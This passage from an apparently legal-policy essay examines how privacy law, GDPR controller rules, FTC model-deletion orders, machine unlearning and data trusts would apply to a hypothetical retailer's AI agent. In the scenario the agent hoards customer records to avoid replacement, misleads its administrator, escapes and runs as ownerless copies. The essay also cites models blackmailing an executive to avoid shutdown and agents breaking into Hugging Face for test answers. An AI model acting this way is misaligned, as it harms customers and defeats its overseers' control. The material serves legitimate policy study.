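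Because of the words "or effect", a company whose agent pursues an unendorsed goal can break the rule without intending harm. The Act's preamble makes an allowance for distortion caused by outside factors that the company could not foresee or control. A defence lawyer would probably argue that this covers an agent's unendorsed goal, but the argument should fail because the goal is inside the system. The word "purposefully" offers a better defence, since the company had no such purpose, though it is unclear whether the agent's own aim would count.

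The harm threshold is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the retailer's agent, which needs accounts to stay open, falsely tells customers that closing an account cancels the guarantee on their sofa. This deception changes what they do, but a customer who keeps an account she meant to close has hardly suffered significant harm. The ban therefore probably does not apply unless a regulator can add up many small harms. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured harm below the Act's threshold, partly because minor harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society.

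| Rule | Does it depend on someone's profit? | On intent? | On the effect on the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuboff's front-end ban | No | No | No, collecting without the person's choice is enough |
| Zuboff's back-end ban | Yes, on a sale | No | No |
| EU limits on targeted advertising | Yes, on a paid advertisement | No, but the platform must know that a user is a minor | No |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | No | Not if the effect is there | Yes, on a distorted decision and significant harm |

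### The back-end ban and the retailer's agent

The retailer's agent has no advertisers, and it hoards records only to avoid being replaced. It would therefore keep hoarding them in all three versions of the case even if the EU banned all trade in predictions of human behaviour.

The ban might still hinder an escaped agent, because these markets are open to almost any buyer who can pay. Suppose the ownerless copies need money to rent computers and raise it by selling sofas that do not exist. If they used an invented name, an advertising platform would sell them access to the people most likely to order one. If the ban closed this market, the copies would have to find those people themselves. This is speculative, and platforms check some advertisers' identities. But in this case the ban would stop the platform from selling, so it would work even if nobody learned who the buyer was.

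### The front-end ban and the data within reach

The front-end ban fits this case better, because records that no company collected cannot leak, whoever controls the agent and whoever gains. It would remove the browsing histories, the profiles that the retailer bought from other firms, and the guesses about who is pregnant or short of money. But the agent would still have much of its data, such as the names and addresses that customers knowingly give to have a sofa delivered.

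Companies that obeyed the ban would store less data. An out-of-control agent would then have less to take with it, and an ownerless agent that broke into other companies would find less in each of them. The ban would not stop an ownerless agent from collecting data itself, since there would be nobody to fine.

A smaller store of personal data means less damage from leaks and less material for impersonating people. It would also weaken an agent's influence over people if influence depended on knowing a lot about them, as Zuboff's account suggests. Researchers have tested on a large scale since 2025 whether it does.

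### Persuasion without a profile

The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

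The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversations. One put the participant's opinion and their reasons for it into the model's instructions. Another trained models on conversations paired with this kind of information and nine facts about the participant, such as age, gender and party. The third used the same information to choose between possible replies.

They also tested training for persuasiveness in general. The most effective method used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot wrote at least twelve possible replies at every turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

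| What the researchers changed | Extra persuasion, in points | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data about the participant | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Reward model added to open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model added to leading commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (estimate) | 1.59 | 10.6 |

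Hackenburg and colleagues found that no method of personalisation added more than one point to persuasiveness. Training clearly helped open models more than personal data did, but the reward model did little for commercial models. The commercial developers' own training made more difference, since two versions of GPT-4o of similar size differed by 3.5 points. A small open model with the reward model was at least as persuasive as the weaker of those two versions.

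The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims. The strongest combination of methods would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, but 29.7% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. In one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

Chen, Kalla and Le got a different result on prompting in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested seven models on 19,145 Americans. The best prompt varied by model, as an instruction to use information made Claude models and Grok more persuasive but GPT models less persuasive. On immigration, the four models in the first experiment raised support for the position they argued by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. They did this without a profile of the voter.

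Smaller studies of personalisation disagree. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that GPT-4 messages using the reader's data were no more persuasive than general ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for personalisation. Hackenburg and Margetts cautioned in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that their result might be a lower bound, because they had tried only one model and one kind of prompt.

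The main evidence on the other side is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated for about ten minutes against either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of moving the participant towards its side. Without them, its odds were 22% higher, a difference that could have been chance.

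The two results may be compatible. The debate prompt limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage, which left little room for the factual claims that were associated with persuasion in the larger study. Short messages may also gain more from tailoring. Each of the four set-ups had only 150 debates, and the true advantage could plausibly lie between 26% and 161%. The larger study deserves more weight, at least for long conversations.

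### Steering a shopper

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested persuasion in shopping, which is much closer to the retailer's customer service agent than politics is. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Behind the scenes, they randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one. With a chatbot that merely listed them first, 26.8% did, which was more than the 20% expected from random choice, but the difference from the search page could be chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered this only to 55.5%, and that drop could be chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide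 what it was doing, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, and participants were very poor at identifying which books it had promoted.

The chatbots' success was mainly associated with disparaging the other books, either by attaching warnings to them or by describing them in a flat sentence. Tailoring also helped, but the chatbots did this by linking a book to tastes the shopper had stated, so a ban on secretly taking people's experience would not prevent it. The ban on trading predictions would not stop a shop from using these tactics to sell its own goods either. A retailer that told its agent to push the sofas with the highest margins would not be trading predictions about its customers.

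The EU ban on manipulative systems would be hard to apply to the same case, because buying a second-choice sofa is not significant harm. The ban also requires both a forbidden technique and an effect. Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations about public policy, finance and health with 10,101 participants across the US, the UK and India. The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. A regulator who counted those techniques in the transcripts could therefore miss the most effective conversations.

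The researchers chose the persuasive aim in all these experiments, so the results show what models can do, not what an agent with its own goal would do. Most participants were paid volunteers, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people outside a survey would sit through long, fact-filled political discussions with a chatbot. This matters less for the retailer's agent, because customers who want a refund have to talk to it.

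### The person with the off switch

The hoarding agent mainly needs to influence the administrator who could withdraw its permissions. It could flood her with plausible technical reasons to leave the storage alone, some of them false, and the experiments suggest this would work better than studying her personality. Familiarity may also help. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Changes in how close people felt to it and how useful they found it came mainly from repeated contact, whether or not the chatbot had information about them. Staff who work with the agent every day would have had months of contact.

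Personal data would also give the agent the power to threaten people. In a simulation that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies threatened to expose an executive's affair, which they had learned about from company emails, to stop him from replacing them. They needed only one embarrassing fact, and the front-end ban would not have removed it, because it was in the employer's own email archive and not in data an advertising company had secretly taken. Limiting which messages the agent may read would protect the administrator better.

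### Which systems companies build

A supporter of the bans could accept all this and still argue that they would change which systems exist in a few years. Zuboff points out that surveillance capital built most of the largest computer networks and data centres, and "frontier machine intelligence". Olof-Ors and Smit (2025), in *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust*, argue that human-like chatbots suit the business because people reveal more to something they treat as a companion. Models are also expensive to run, which gives companies a reason to sell influence inside conversations. A company that earns money from influence has a reason to train models for it, and the reward model shows that such training can work. If nobody could buy that influence, fewer companies would pay for the training, and an agent that later developed a goal nobody endorsed would be less practised at persuasion.

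At Harvard in 2024, Zuboff described training AI on copyrighted books, music and artists' voices as stealing, according to Harvard Magazine's *Ending Surveillance Capitalism*. If lawmakers extended the front-end ban to such material, it would limit what developers could use to build any model.

The reply is right about persuasion for pay, but it covers only part of the danger. Models also become more persuasive as they get bigger, and companies make them bigger for reasons unrelated to advertising. Anyone with an open model and enough recorded conversations can train it to persuade, whatever the large companies do. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in pursuit of a test score, during work on hacking ability that no advertiser had paid for.

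The retailer's developer earns money by renting out models, so closing the advertising markets would not affect its income. Google would lose much of the money that now pays for its AI research, but it would have a stronger reason to sell agents that work for businesses, including furniture shops.

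## Individual rights over data, and orders to delete models

Zuboff's bans would protect even people who never think about their data. Individual rights leave the collection legal and give each person a claim against the company. The claim helps only if the person uses it and the company can meet it, which is doubtful when an AI agent has copied the records without telling anyone. American regulators have also used a stronger remedy, ordering companies to delete models built on wrongly obtained data. If the law allowed such an order in the furniture retailer's case, it could remove the model that the retailer's agent runs on.

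### Owning data, or earning wages from it

Some supporters of data ownership would treat personal data as property, and others as work. In *Radical Markets* (2018), Eric Posner and Glen Weyl argue that people whose photos, searches and messages train AI systems are doing unpaid labour, and that companies should pay them, with unions bargaining over the price.

Zuboff's objection that people would still not own the predictions is persuasive because a prediction also depends on other people's data. The estimate that the woman looking at lamps was about to move came from comparing her with thousands of other people, none of whom would own it. Zuboff therefore calls ownership an individual answer to a collective problem.

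Delacroix and Lawrence (2019), in *Bottom-up data Trusts*, call ownership of data "both unlikely and inadequate" as an answer. People tend to imagine it as owning a house, where the owner can keep everybody out. Delacroix and Lawrence think rights over data are more like those of someone whose land borders a river. He may use the water, but so may people upstream and downstream, and public uses such as navigation can come first. Similarly, medical researchers may refuse some requests to delete data. Delacroix and Lawrence also argue that few people have the time or knowledge to monitor what companies do with their data, and that money is poor compensation for the harm. They would prefer people to pool their rights under trustees.

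A right to wages has a further problem here, because it depends on someone earning money, and only the cloud provider earns anything from the agent's hoarding. If the provider charges €5 a month for storage and the retailer has 40,000 customers, dividing the whole fee among them would give each about a hundredth of a cent a month.

A property right could do more, since owners can usually sue over something taken from them even if the taker made no money. Customers who owned their records could sue the retailer for letting its agent copy the data. They would still have to discover the copying and find somebody to sue. EU law already gives them most of this protection without treating data as property.

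### What the GDPR gives people

The rights in the GDPR bind the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The controller normally has a month to answer a request.

| Right | What the controller must do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Give people a copy of their data and explain how it uses them | The controller can hand over only what it can find |
| Erasure | Delete data that it no longer needs or holds unlawfully | It may keep what other laws require, such as invoices |
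| Portability | Hand over the data people provided, in a format another company can use | Covers only data processed under consent or a contract, and the original stays where it is |
| Objection | Stop processing that it justifies by its own or the public interest | It may continue if it has compelling grounds, except for direct marketing |
| Limits on solely automated decisions | Keep a person involved in decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Allows exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent, mostly with a right to human review |

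An honest retailer could break these rules without knowing it. Suppose a customer asks for a copy of her data. The staff send everything they can find but miss the data the agent has been storing. When she then closes her account and asks for erasure, they delete her record from the main database but not the agent's copy. If the agent handles customer-service mail, her request may even go to the agent itself, whose goal depends on keeping the records.

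*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, covers part of this problem. An agent's memory and logs can contain personal data, sometimes about people whose data the company had no reason to process. The regulator expects companies to design agents so that staff can carry out people's requests about their data. That should work for memory the company set up, but it would not help staff find data the agent stored somewhere it chose itself.

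The AEPD also recommends a minimum safeguard called the "rule of 2", under which an agent needs human supervision if it takes in unchecked material from outside, has access to sensitive information and acts automatically. The retailer's agent does all three, because it reads whatever customers write, opens their records and issues refunds. The rule is meant to stop attackers who hide instructions in a message, but it might also have stopped the hoarding, since a person approving the agent's actions could have asked why it was copying records into unused storage.

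The limits on automated decisions are better suited to unendorsed goals than the other rights are, but they don't cover hoarding, because copying a record is not a decision about the customer. If the agent began refusing refunds to people who wanted to close their accounts, a customer could demand that a person reconsider, without showing why the agent had refused or that anybody had gained. She would have to show that the refusal had a legal or similarly serious effect on her, which is easier for a €3,000 kitchen than for a small purchase.

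### Who the controller is

The GDPR defines the controller as the person, company, public authority or other body that determines the purposes and means of processing, alone or with others. When the retailer's agent started copying records to avoid being replaced, it determined both the purpose and the means, but it cannot be the controller because it is neither a person nor an organisation.

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, accepted in its January 2026 report *Data protection and privacy risks* that agents may reuse information for new purposes and that companies lack full control over them. It said companies remain responsible because they still choose whether to deploy an agent and how much risk to accept. The ICO does not present the report as formal guidance.

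*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) offers a legal argument for the same conclusion. It argues that deploying an agent that can settle the purposes and means for itself is already a decision about purposes and means, so the controller cannot blame the agent. It also cites regulators who have rejected similar excuses. Several held Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, responsible for its software's automatic collection of more than three billion images of faces. The Dutch regulator dismissed a tax authority's argument that no human had decided to discriminate when its scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters.

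These precedents help less than they seem to, because the organisations had chosen the activity in question. Clearview wanted the face images it collected, whereas the retailer never wanted the hoarded data. Reed and colleagues also assume that people set an agent's goals and the agent chooses only how to reach them, so their argument applies better to unwanted means than to unwanted aims.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar question about contractors in a 2023 case about a Lithuanian Covid-19 app. It held that a regulator may not fine a controller for what its contractor did with data for the contractor's own purposes. The retailer's lawyer could compare the agent to such a contractor, but a contractor that pursues its own purposes becomes a controller itself, so people still have somebody to hold responsible. An agent cannot replace the retailer as controller.

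A 2024 case about unwanted marketing letters from a German legal publisher seems closer, because an agent that the retailer runs is more like a disobedient employee than an independent contractor. The Court held that a company cannot avoid paying compensation merely by showing that somebody acting under its authority failed to follow its instructions.

Even if a court accepted the retailer's argument, the retailer would still be the controller of its own customer database and would have a duty to keep it secure. The argument would therefore affect which rule the retailer broke more than whether it was responsible. A fine requires at least negligence, so a retailer that had restricted and monitored its agent might avoid one. But Reed and colleagues point out that companies also have an incentive to monitor their agents less, because close monitoring produces evidence against them and a company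 that barely looks can plead ignorance.

| Version of the retailer's agent | Likely controller of the hoarded records | What an erasure request can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the firm | The retailer | Deletion, once the staff find the copies |
| Out of control | The retailer for the original copying, but doubtful for what the escaped copies do later | Deletion only where the cloud provider can identify the accounts, though customers can still claim compensation |
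| Ownerless | Nobody whom the customers can identify | Nothing, unless the records turn up with somebody they can find |

The middle row is doubtful because the Court decides who the controller is separately for each operation. In a 2019 case, it held the operator of a website that embedded Facebook's "Like" button jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending them to Facebook, but not for what Facebook then did with the data. The retailer could therefore argue that it was not the controller for anything the escaped copies did under their own accounts.

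The model's developer and the cloud provider are probably processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. Either could become a controller by using the records for its own purposes, for example if the developer trained its next model on them. European regulators expect to settle such roles case by case. Their joint board, the EDPB, says so about companies that collect web pages for AI training in its consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026).

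### The proposed amendments

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to reduce companies' compliance costs (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The proposal would let companies refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. It would also make it easier for companies to rely on a contract to justify solely automated decisions. A study by the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the package would weaken workers' rights over their data (reported in Turki 2026, *Digitaler Omnibus*, on the German news site netzpolitik.org). Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

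The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the present definition of personal data and make AI training easier (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). They also want clearer wording on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes or similar substitutes (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the website behind GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. No outlet seems to have reported a final vote on them.

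None of the reported changes would affect who counts as the controller. Weaker access rights could still matter to the retailer's customers, because a request that makes staff search every system is one of the few ways hidden copies might be found. Looser rules on AI training would also leave fewer models that a regulator could say were built on wrongly obtained data.

### The Everalbum order

Regulators find it easier to keep data out of a model than to deal with a model that already contains it. On 4 December 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several global technology companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that their agents could reach. People who had written to an agent's user would probably not have known that the agent was reading their messages.

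The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has sometimes ordered companies to delete models they had already trained. In 2023 one of its officials called this a "significant part" of its AI strategy, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Lawyers call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after disgorgement orders, which make wrongdoers hand over their profits. Mintz also reports that Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter traced the power to the FTC's authority to order relief reasonably tailored to the violation.

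The best-known order, from 2021, concerns Everalbum, whose app Ever stored people's photos and videos. The company had said it would not apply face recognition unless users turned it on, but the FTC alleged that the feature was on by default for most users, who could not turn it off until April 2019. The company had also taken millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public images to develop face recognition technology, some of which it sold to other businesses. It had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, after promising to delete them.

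The settlement made Everalbum delete the photos and videos of users who had left, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without express consent, and the face recognition models it had built. The last requirement was new. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a model's abilities come from the data it learned from, so a company that deleted only the photos would keep much of their value. The order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the users' data, so Everalbum also had to delete models trained partly on public images. It had ninety days to comply and had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

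The order may have had little effect on the company. By then it had become Paravision, a face recognition business, and it said it had already released a new model that used none of the app's data.

### Later orders

The FTC had used the remedy once before Everalbum, against Cambridge Analytica, and has used it several times since.

| Year | Company | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
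|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cambridge Analytica | Deceptive collection of Facebook users' data | The data and any algorithms or equations that originated from them |
| 2022 | WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) | Collecting children's data through a diet app without parental consent | The data and any algorithms derived from them |
| 2023 | Ring, owned by Amazon | Letting staff view customers' home videos and using the videos to train algorithms | Data products, including models and algorithms, from videos it had unlawfully reviewed |
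| 2023 | Edmodo, an education technology company | Collecting pupils' data without proper consent | Models and algorithms developed with those data |
| 2023 | Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | Face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | The images and any data, models or algorithms derived from them |
| 2024 | Avast, a security software company | Selling users' browsing histories | The histories it had passed to its subsidiary Jumpshot, and algorithms derived from them |
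| 2025 | Gravy Analytics, a data broker | Selling location data without checking for consent | Past location data and data products developed from them |

The FTC does not always order companies to delete models along with data. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement* contrasts the Ring order with a second Amazon settlement from the same period, which required the company to delete voice recordings and children's data.

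Rite Aid is the most interesting case for AI agents, because the main complaint was about what the system did to shoppers. The order also banned the company from using face recognition for security for five years. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes a wider trend in this direction, in which the FTC at first ordered companies to delete models trained on unlawfully collected data, and regulators and litigants in other countries have since taken up the remedy as its scope has grown.

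The European Data Protection Board said in a 2024 opinion that national regulators may order a company to delete a model it developed by unlawfully processing personal data, if lesser measures would not be enough.

The American trend now seems to have reversed. The FTC approved the Gravy Analytics order in January 2025, days before the change of administration, and there seems to be no reliable report of a newer model deletion order. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said people viewed such deletions as "the more extreme measures". He kept every option open but said that a remedy has to solve the problem. The same day, the FTC released a settlement in which the dating companies OkCupid and Match agreed to stop allegedly deceptive data practices. The agency has also cancelled a 2024 order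 against Rytr, a maker of AI writing software. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025), this suggests that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it acts against AI products.

### Whether an order could reach the retailer's agent

These orders, as worded, would not cover the retailer's agent. They cover models that a company built from wrongly obtained data, and the agent's model existed before the hoarding started and was not trained on the hoarded records. The hoarding itself probably breaks data protection law. OpenAI's agents downloaded private code from Hugging Face, but their models were not built from that code either. An order of this kind could apply only if OpenAI trained a later model on it.

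A legislature could remove this obstacle by allowing deletion orders based on what a system did, regardless of where its training data came from. The EU's AI Act comes close because it lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, though withdrawal takes a model off the market without destroying it.

Deletion also requires somebody who holds every copy of the weights. While the retailer's agent is inside the firm, the developer holds them all, but deleting the model would take it away from every other customer to solve a problem that one administrator can solve by withdrawing the agent's permissions. Deletion becomes more attractive once the agent is out of control, because escaped copies of the agent still send their requests to the developer's service. Withdrawing the model would stop all of them, including those that nobody had found,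 though they might continue if they could switch to another company's model and take their instructions and stored notes with them.

If someone has stolen a model's weights, the developer can delete only its own copy. Models whose weights anyone may download have the same problem from the day of release, even when everyone knows who made them.

Deletion is also hard to verify. Everalbum's managers had good reason to tell the truth in their sworn statement, since lying would have been perjury, but they could swear only to what they knew. The retailer's managers could honestly swear that they had deleted a customer's records while the agent's copies remained in storage that nobody used. An inspector can search the computers a company lists, but cannot prove that no other copy exists.

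Destroying a model can also destroy evidence. Anthropic revised its first account of its models' break-ins partly by re-running one of the models, which it could not have done if it had deleted that model. After an incident, an order to lock away the weights and give investigators access would often be better than an order to delete them, though it would leave one more copy that someone could steal.

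### Removing particular data from a model

If regulators could make a company remove only the offending data, they would not have to destroy the whole model. Ideally, the model would then behave as if it had never been trained on that data. Retraining from scratch without the data achieves this, but at the full cost of training.

Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, found a way to make retraining cheaper. They divide the data into S separate parts, train one model on each, and let the models vote on every answer. To remove one person's record, the company retrains only the model that saw it, which takes roughly 1/S of the work. If k requests arrive together and fall at random, the expected number of models to retrain is

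S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^k).

If the training data is split into 20 parts, with a separate model trained on each, one deletion request requires retraining one model, 20 requests require retraining about 13, and 100 require retraining nearly all of them. The method also works poorly for large language models, because their abilities depend on training a single model on an enormous amount of text.

Researchers have therefore tried to adjust finished language models, for example by training them further to give wrong or empty answers about the material in question, with poor results. *MUSE* (Shi et al., 2024) tested eight such methods on models with seven billion parameters. Most of the methods reduced the models' ability to recite or answer questions about the material, but all except one still leaked whether it had been in the training data. The methods also often damaged the models' general abilities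 and worked poorly for repeated removal requests.

Removed knowledge can also come back. In *Does Your LLM Truly Unlearn?* (2024), Zhang and colleagues tested removal methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, and 83% after the researchers rounded the weights to four bits, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. The removal had changed the weights so little that rounding mostly undid it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger trained a model on some of the removed facts and recovered 88% of its original accuracy on the others. These models were much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and methods may have improved, but only retraining from scratch without the data guarantees that the data are gone.

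Companies often block a model's output instead of changing the model. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained in 2024 that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birth date for a public figure. OpenAI had said it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything about him. Such a filter may satisfy someone who wants a false statement to disappear, but it has no effect on a copy of the weights that runs without it.

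Even perfect removal of facts about people would not stop the retailer's agent from hoarding, because it does not hoard because of anything it learned about a customer. But bad conduct can come from particular training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. If the hoarding came from a similar batch of examples, the developer could go back to an earlier version of the model and retrain it without them. A data protection regulator probably could not order this, because nobody would have obtained the examples wrongly.

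## Data trusts, from pooled personal rights to a gate on training data

Individual data rights do little for the furniture retailer's customers because each customer has to notice a problem, send a request and check the answer alone. A data trust gives that work to trustees, who do it for many people at once.

Data trusts come in two designs. In one, trustees manage people's rights over records that companies already hold, which would include those the retailer's agent is hoarding. In the other, a national body controls the material that developers train models on, so it would affect the agent before anybody built it.

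### Trustees who owe their members loyalty

Delacroix and Lawrence base their data trusts on English law, in which a trustee holds something valuable and must manage it for others. In a data trust, the trustees would hold legal rights, such as the GDPR's rights to see, move and erase one's data. People would choose a trust whose terms they liked and pool their rights in it. The trustees would then negotiate with companies, or refuse them, on behalf of all the members.

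Trustees owe their members undivided loyalty, which is stricter than a duty to take reasonable care. They may draw a salary but may not profit from the trust, and if a member sues, the trustees have to show that they acted properly. Delacroix and Lawrence reject a proposal by the law professor Jack Balkin to put a lighter version of this duty on platforms, because a company that earns money from data cannot be loyal both to its shareholders and to the people the data describe.

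They want many competing trusts, so that people can switch. One trust might agree in advance to give members' supermarket loyalty-card records to researchers who study diet, because people describe their own eating inaccurately. Some trusts would therefore exist to increase data sharing, and every transfer would create another copy that an agent could reach.

A trust has bargaining power only if it can take data away from a company, and the law gives it little help. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to bring complaints and court cases for them, but has no such provision for exercising their rights of access, portability and erasure. Delacroix and Lawrence think national legislatures could add this without breaching EU law. A company also has a month to answer a request, while Delacroix and Lawrence think a working trust would need machine-to-machine answers within milliseconds.

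### A national gate on training data

One person who withholds data has almost no bargaining power over an AI developer, because a model learns from so much text that a few missing pages hardly affect it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) therefore proposes a national public trust that would copy the open web, take in user data from the big platforms, and collect the ratings that paid workers give to models' answers. Commercial developers would license this material for a share of their models' revenue, and the money would support artists and others whose work the models draw on. The trust could also set conditions, such as regular audits or a rule that developers offer a model only through an online service with usage limits.

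These conditions bind developers only if they cannot get the data elsewhere. Chan and colleagues think a ban on scraping, the automated copying of web pages, would be infeasible and would hurt archives and researchers. They suggest a law requiring developers to get the trust's permission before training a commercial model on scraped data or, failing that, a voluntary label like Fair Trade.

They also propose three checks on developers who promise to use only the trust's data. The trust would hide secret pairs of inputs and answers in the data, so that a model trained on it would give the secret answers to the secret inputs. This would prove that the developer had used the trust's data, but not that it had used nothing else. The developer would also save snapshots of the weights during training and list the data used between them. The trust would repeat the training between some of the snapshots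 and compare the results. Finally, the cloud provider would check that the model it runs has the same digital fingerprint as the one the trust approved.

Repeating the whole training run would cost as much as the run itself, so the trust has to sample. If a share q of the intervals between snapshots involved forbidden data, and the trust rechecks k intervals at random, its chance of hitting at least one of them is about

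1 − (1 − q)^k.

Suppose a training run has 1,000 intervals and the trust rechecks 50 of them, at about 5% of the cost of training. If the developer used forbidden data in 50 intervals, the trust has a 92% chance of rechecking at least one of them. If the developer used forbidden data in only ten, the chance is about 40%. These figures assume that an interval with forbidden data always fails the check, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that no method comes with a formal guarantee against faked records. They also acknowledge a gap in the last check. If a developer runs the model on its own computers and nobody else has the final weights, the trust can do little to verify which model is in use.

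### Which powers need somebody to profit

| Power | Does it need somebody's profit? | What else it needs | Effect on a model already trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royalty on revenue | Yes | A way to see the developer's sales | Lasts as long as the model earns money |
| Refusal of training data | No | A developer who wants the data | None |
| Audits | No | A developer who wants the data | Possible, if the licence requires them |
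| Limits on access to the model | No | A developer who wants the data and holds every copy of the weights | Lasts until somebody leaks or steals the weights |
| Withdrawal of members' records | No | A company that obeys, or a trust that holds the records | None on the model, but the agent can read less |

A royalty would do nothing about the hoarding. If the trust took 2% of the revenue from the retailer's model, the developer would pay the same whether or not the agent copied customer records, and the trust would collect nothing from a copy running on stolen weights. The money could also weaken the trust. Chan and colleagues suggest that the trust keep some of it to avoid depending on the government, which might press for data to build a model for its intelligence services. But a trust funded by a share of sales has a reason not to hold up a developer whose sales are growing.

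The other powers would work on a laboratory that gave its models away, as long as it wanted the data. A British case suggests that refusing to share data can work where nobody is seeking profit. In 2021 NHS Digital, a public body, announced a new way of collecting patients' records from family doctors. More than a million people opted out within a month, and the NHS paused the scheme, according to the University of Manchester's *General Practice Data Trust (GPDT) Projects*. They did this without trustees, although campaigners and press criticism probably helped.

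Audits could address unendorsed goals most directly. The audits Chan and colleagues describe mainly check the quality of a model's output, but a trust could add a test for hoarding. They also want the trust to keep important test material, such as tests of a model's tendency to seek power, out of the training data. The retailer's agent shows something like this tendency when it keeps permissions it no longer needs. If the trust never released the answers, a developer could not train a model on them, even by accident, though the model might still recognise that it was being tested.

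### What the gate can do after training

Withholding training data has no effect on a finished model, which no longer needs it. When the retailer's agent starts hoarding in spring, its model has already been trained. The trust can then only refuse to supply data for the developer's next model until the developer fixes the fault. This gives the trust leverage over a developer that plans another model, whether or not the hoarding earned anything. But it works over months, and a developer that is leaving the business can ignore it.

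Developers also update models already in use, often with feedback from users. Chan and colleagues would put this feedback under the trust's control too. The trust could then block an update, but the old version would keep running, so this power could not replace an order to withdraw or delete a model.

### Data that the trust does not control

Chan and colleagues suggested that the trust could start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but anyone could already download that archive without going through a trust. A trust founded now could not recall what developers have copied so far. It would mainly control new text, private records and people's ratings of AI answers.

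Developers can also do a fair amount with text that needs no special permission. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues gathered eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text and used it to train two models with seven billion parameters each. Both performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of that size. These models are small by current standards, so the result does not show that a leading developer could manage without the rest of the web.

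American developers may not need permission for much of the rest either. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that it was fair use for Anthropic to train models on books it had bought, but not to keep a library of pirated ones. If other courts agree, an American trust would need a new statute to stop developers from training on text they had obtained lawfully.

Chan and colleagues also foresaw that models could weaken a trust by generating training data themselves, so they argued for founding one early, before human data became less important. Developers have since relied more on training that rewards a model for solving problems with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model this way without giving it human-written reasoning to imitate. The model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to more than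 70%. DeepSeek had first trained the model on ordinary text, so a trust's control over data would still matter at that stage, but the trust would have little to withhold at the later stage. Agents may pick up unwanted methods there, because the training rewards results. OpenAI's agents used such a method when they broke into Hugging Face in search of test answers.

### Distillation

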